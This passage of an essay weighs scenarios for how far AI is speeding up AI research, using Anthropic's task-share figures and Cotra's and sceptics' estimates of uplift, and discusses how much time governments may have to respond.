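| Explosion | Rises towards 100% | Shrinks to almost nothing | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | Rises towards 100% | Shrinks | Levels off because research yields too little |
| Amdahl's law | Stops below 100% | The same few hard tasks remain | Rises to a limit |
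| Expanding pie | Rises on an old task list but less on a new one | New kinds of tasks keep appearing | May be very fast |

All four are compatible with a task share that rises from 1% to 26% while progress speeds up. Suppose AI can never take over the last 20% of research. On the straight line through Anthropic's two figures, the share would reach 80% around September 2027 and only then stop rising. Without that limit, it would reach 100% in February 2028. Statisticians would have at most five months to notice whether the share had stopped at 80%.

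Experts read the 2026 data in this way. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, concludes from its public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed its threshold. Cotra then works backwards to estimate the uplift, much as Redwood Research did. If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Because good ideas run out faster when research speeds up, the uplift now has to be higher still, perhaps about tenfold.

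A sceptic can reverse this argument. If uplift is only about 2.5, as Kwa estimated, AI can't have doubled the pace, and something else must explain much of the acceleration. Cotra points to informal reports from Anthropic's staff of an uplift of about 12, but people have overestimated their gains from AI before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models, including an unusually large model and more productive researchers. Todd thought more productive researchers were the less likely explanation of the two but could not rule it out.

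Even so, new data can change minds. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and its findings surprised METR's own team. Cotra called measurements from one company, most of them redacted, the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Regular figures from every developer would be much stronger evidence. They would be even more persuasive if experts in both camps recorded their predictions beforehand, for example on whether people's remaining work would shrink or new kinds of tasks would replace the old ones. That difference should be visible well before the task share reaches 80%.

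A warning can also be useful without convincing the sceptics. The workshop participants disagreed about how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments should prepare. An official who gives it a one-in-ten chance may decide to pay for outside evaluators. If the figures rise and the official raises that estimate to two in ten, that may be enough to justify doing more.

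The time available for a response also depends on how soon faster AI research affects everyone else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital may need years to change its procedures and train its staff, however good the latest model is. Toner and colleagues describe other possible delays. An AI system that is excellent at AI research might still need a lot of data or slow trial and error to become good at, say, materials science.

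If this is right, governments may have years to respond to many economic effects after research has sped up, and even quarterly figures might come early enough. But some dangers do not depend on customers changing how they work. A model that can break into computer networks could do harm from inside the company that built it, or after somebody stole it. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. The Census Bureau's survey of AI use would miss this acceleration, but a monthly figure for developers' spending on agents might show it.
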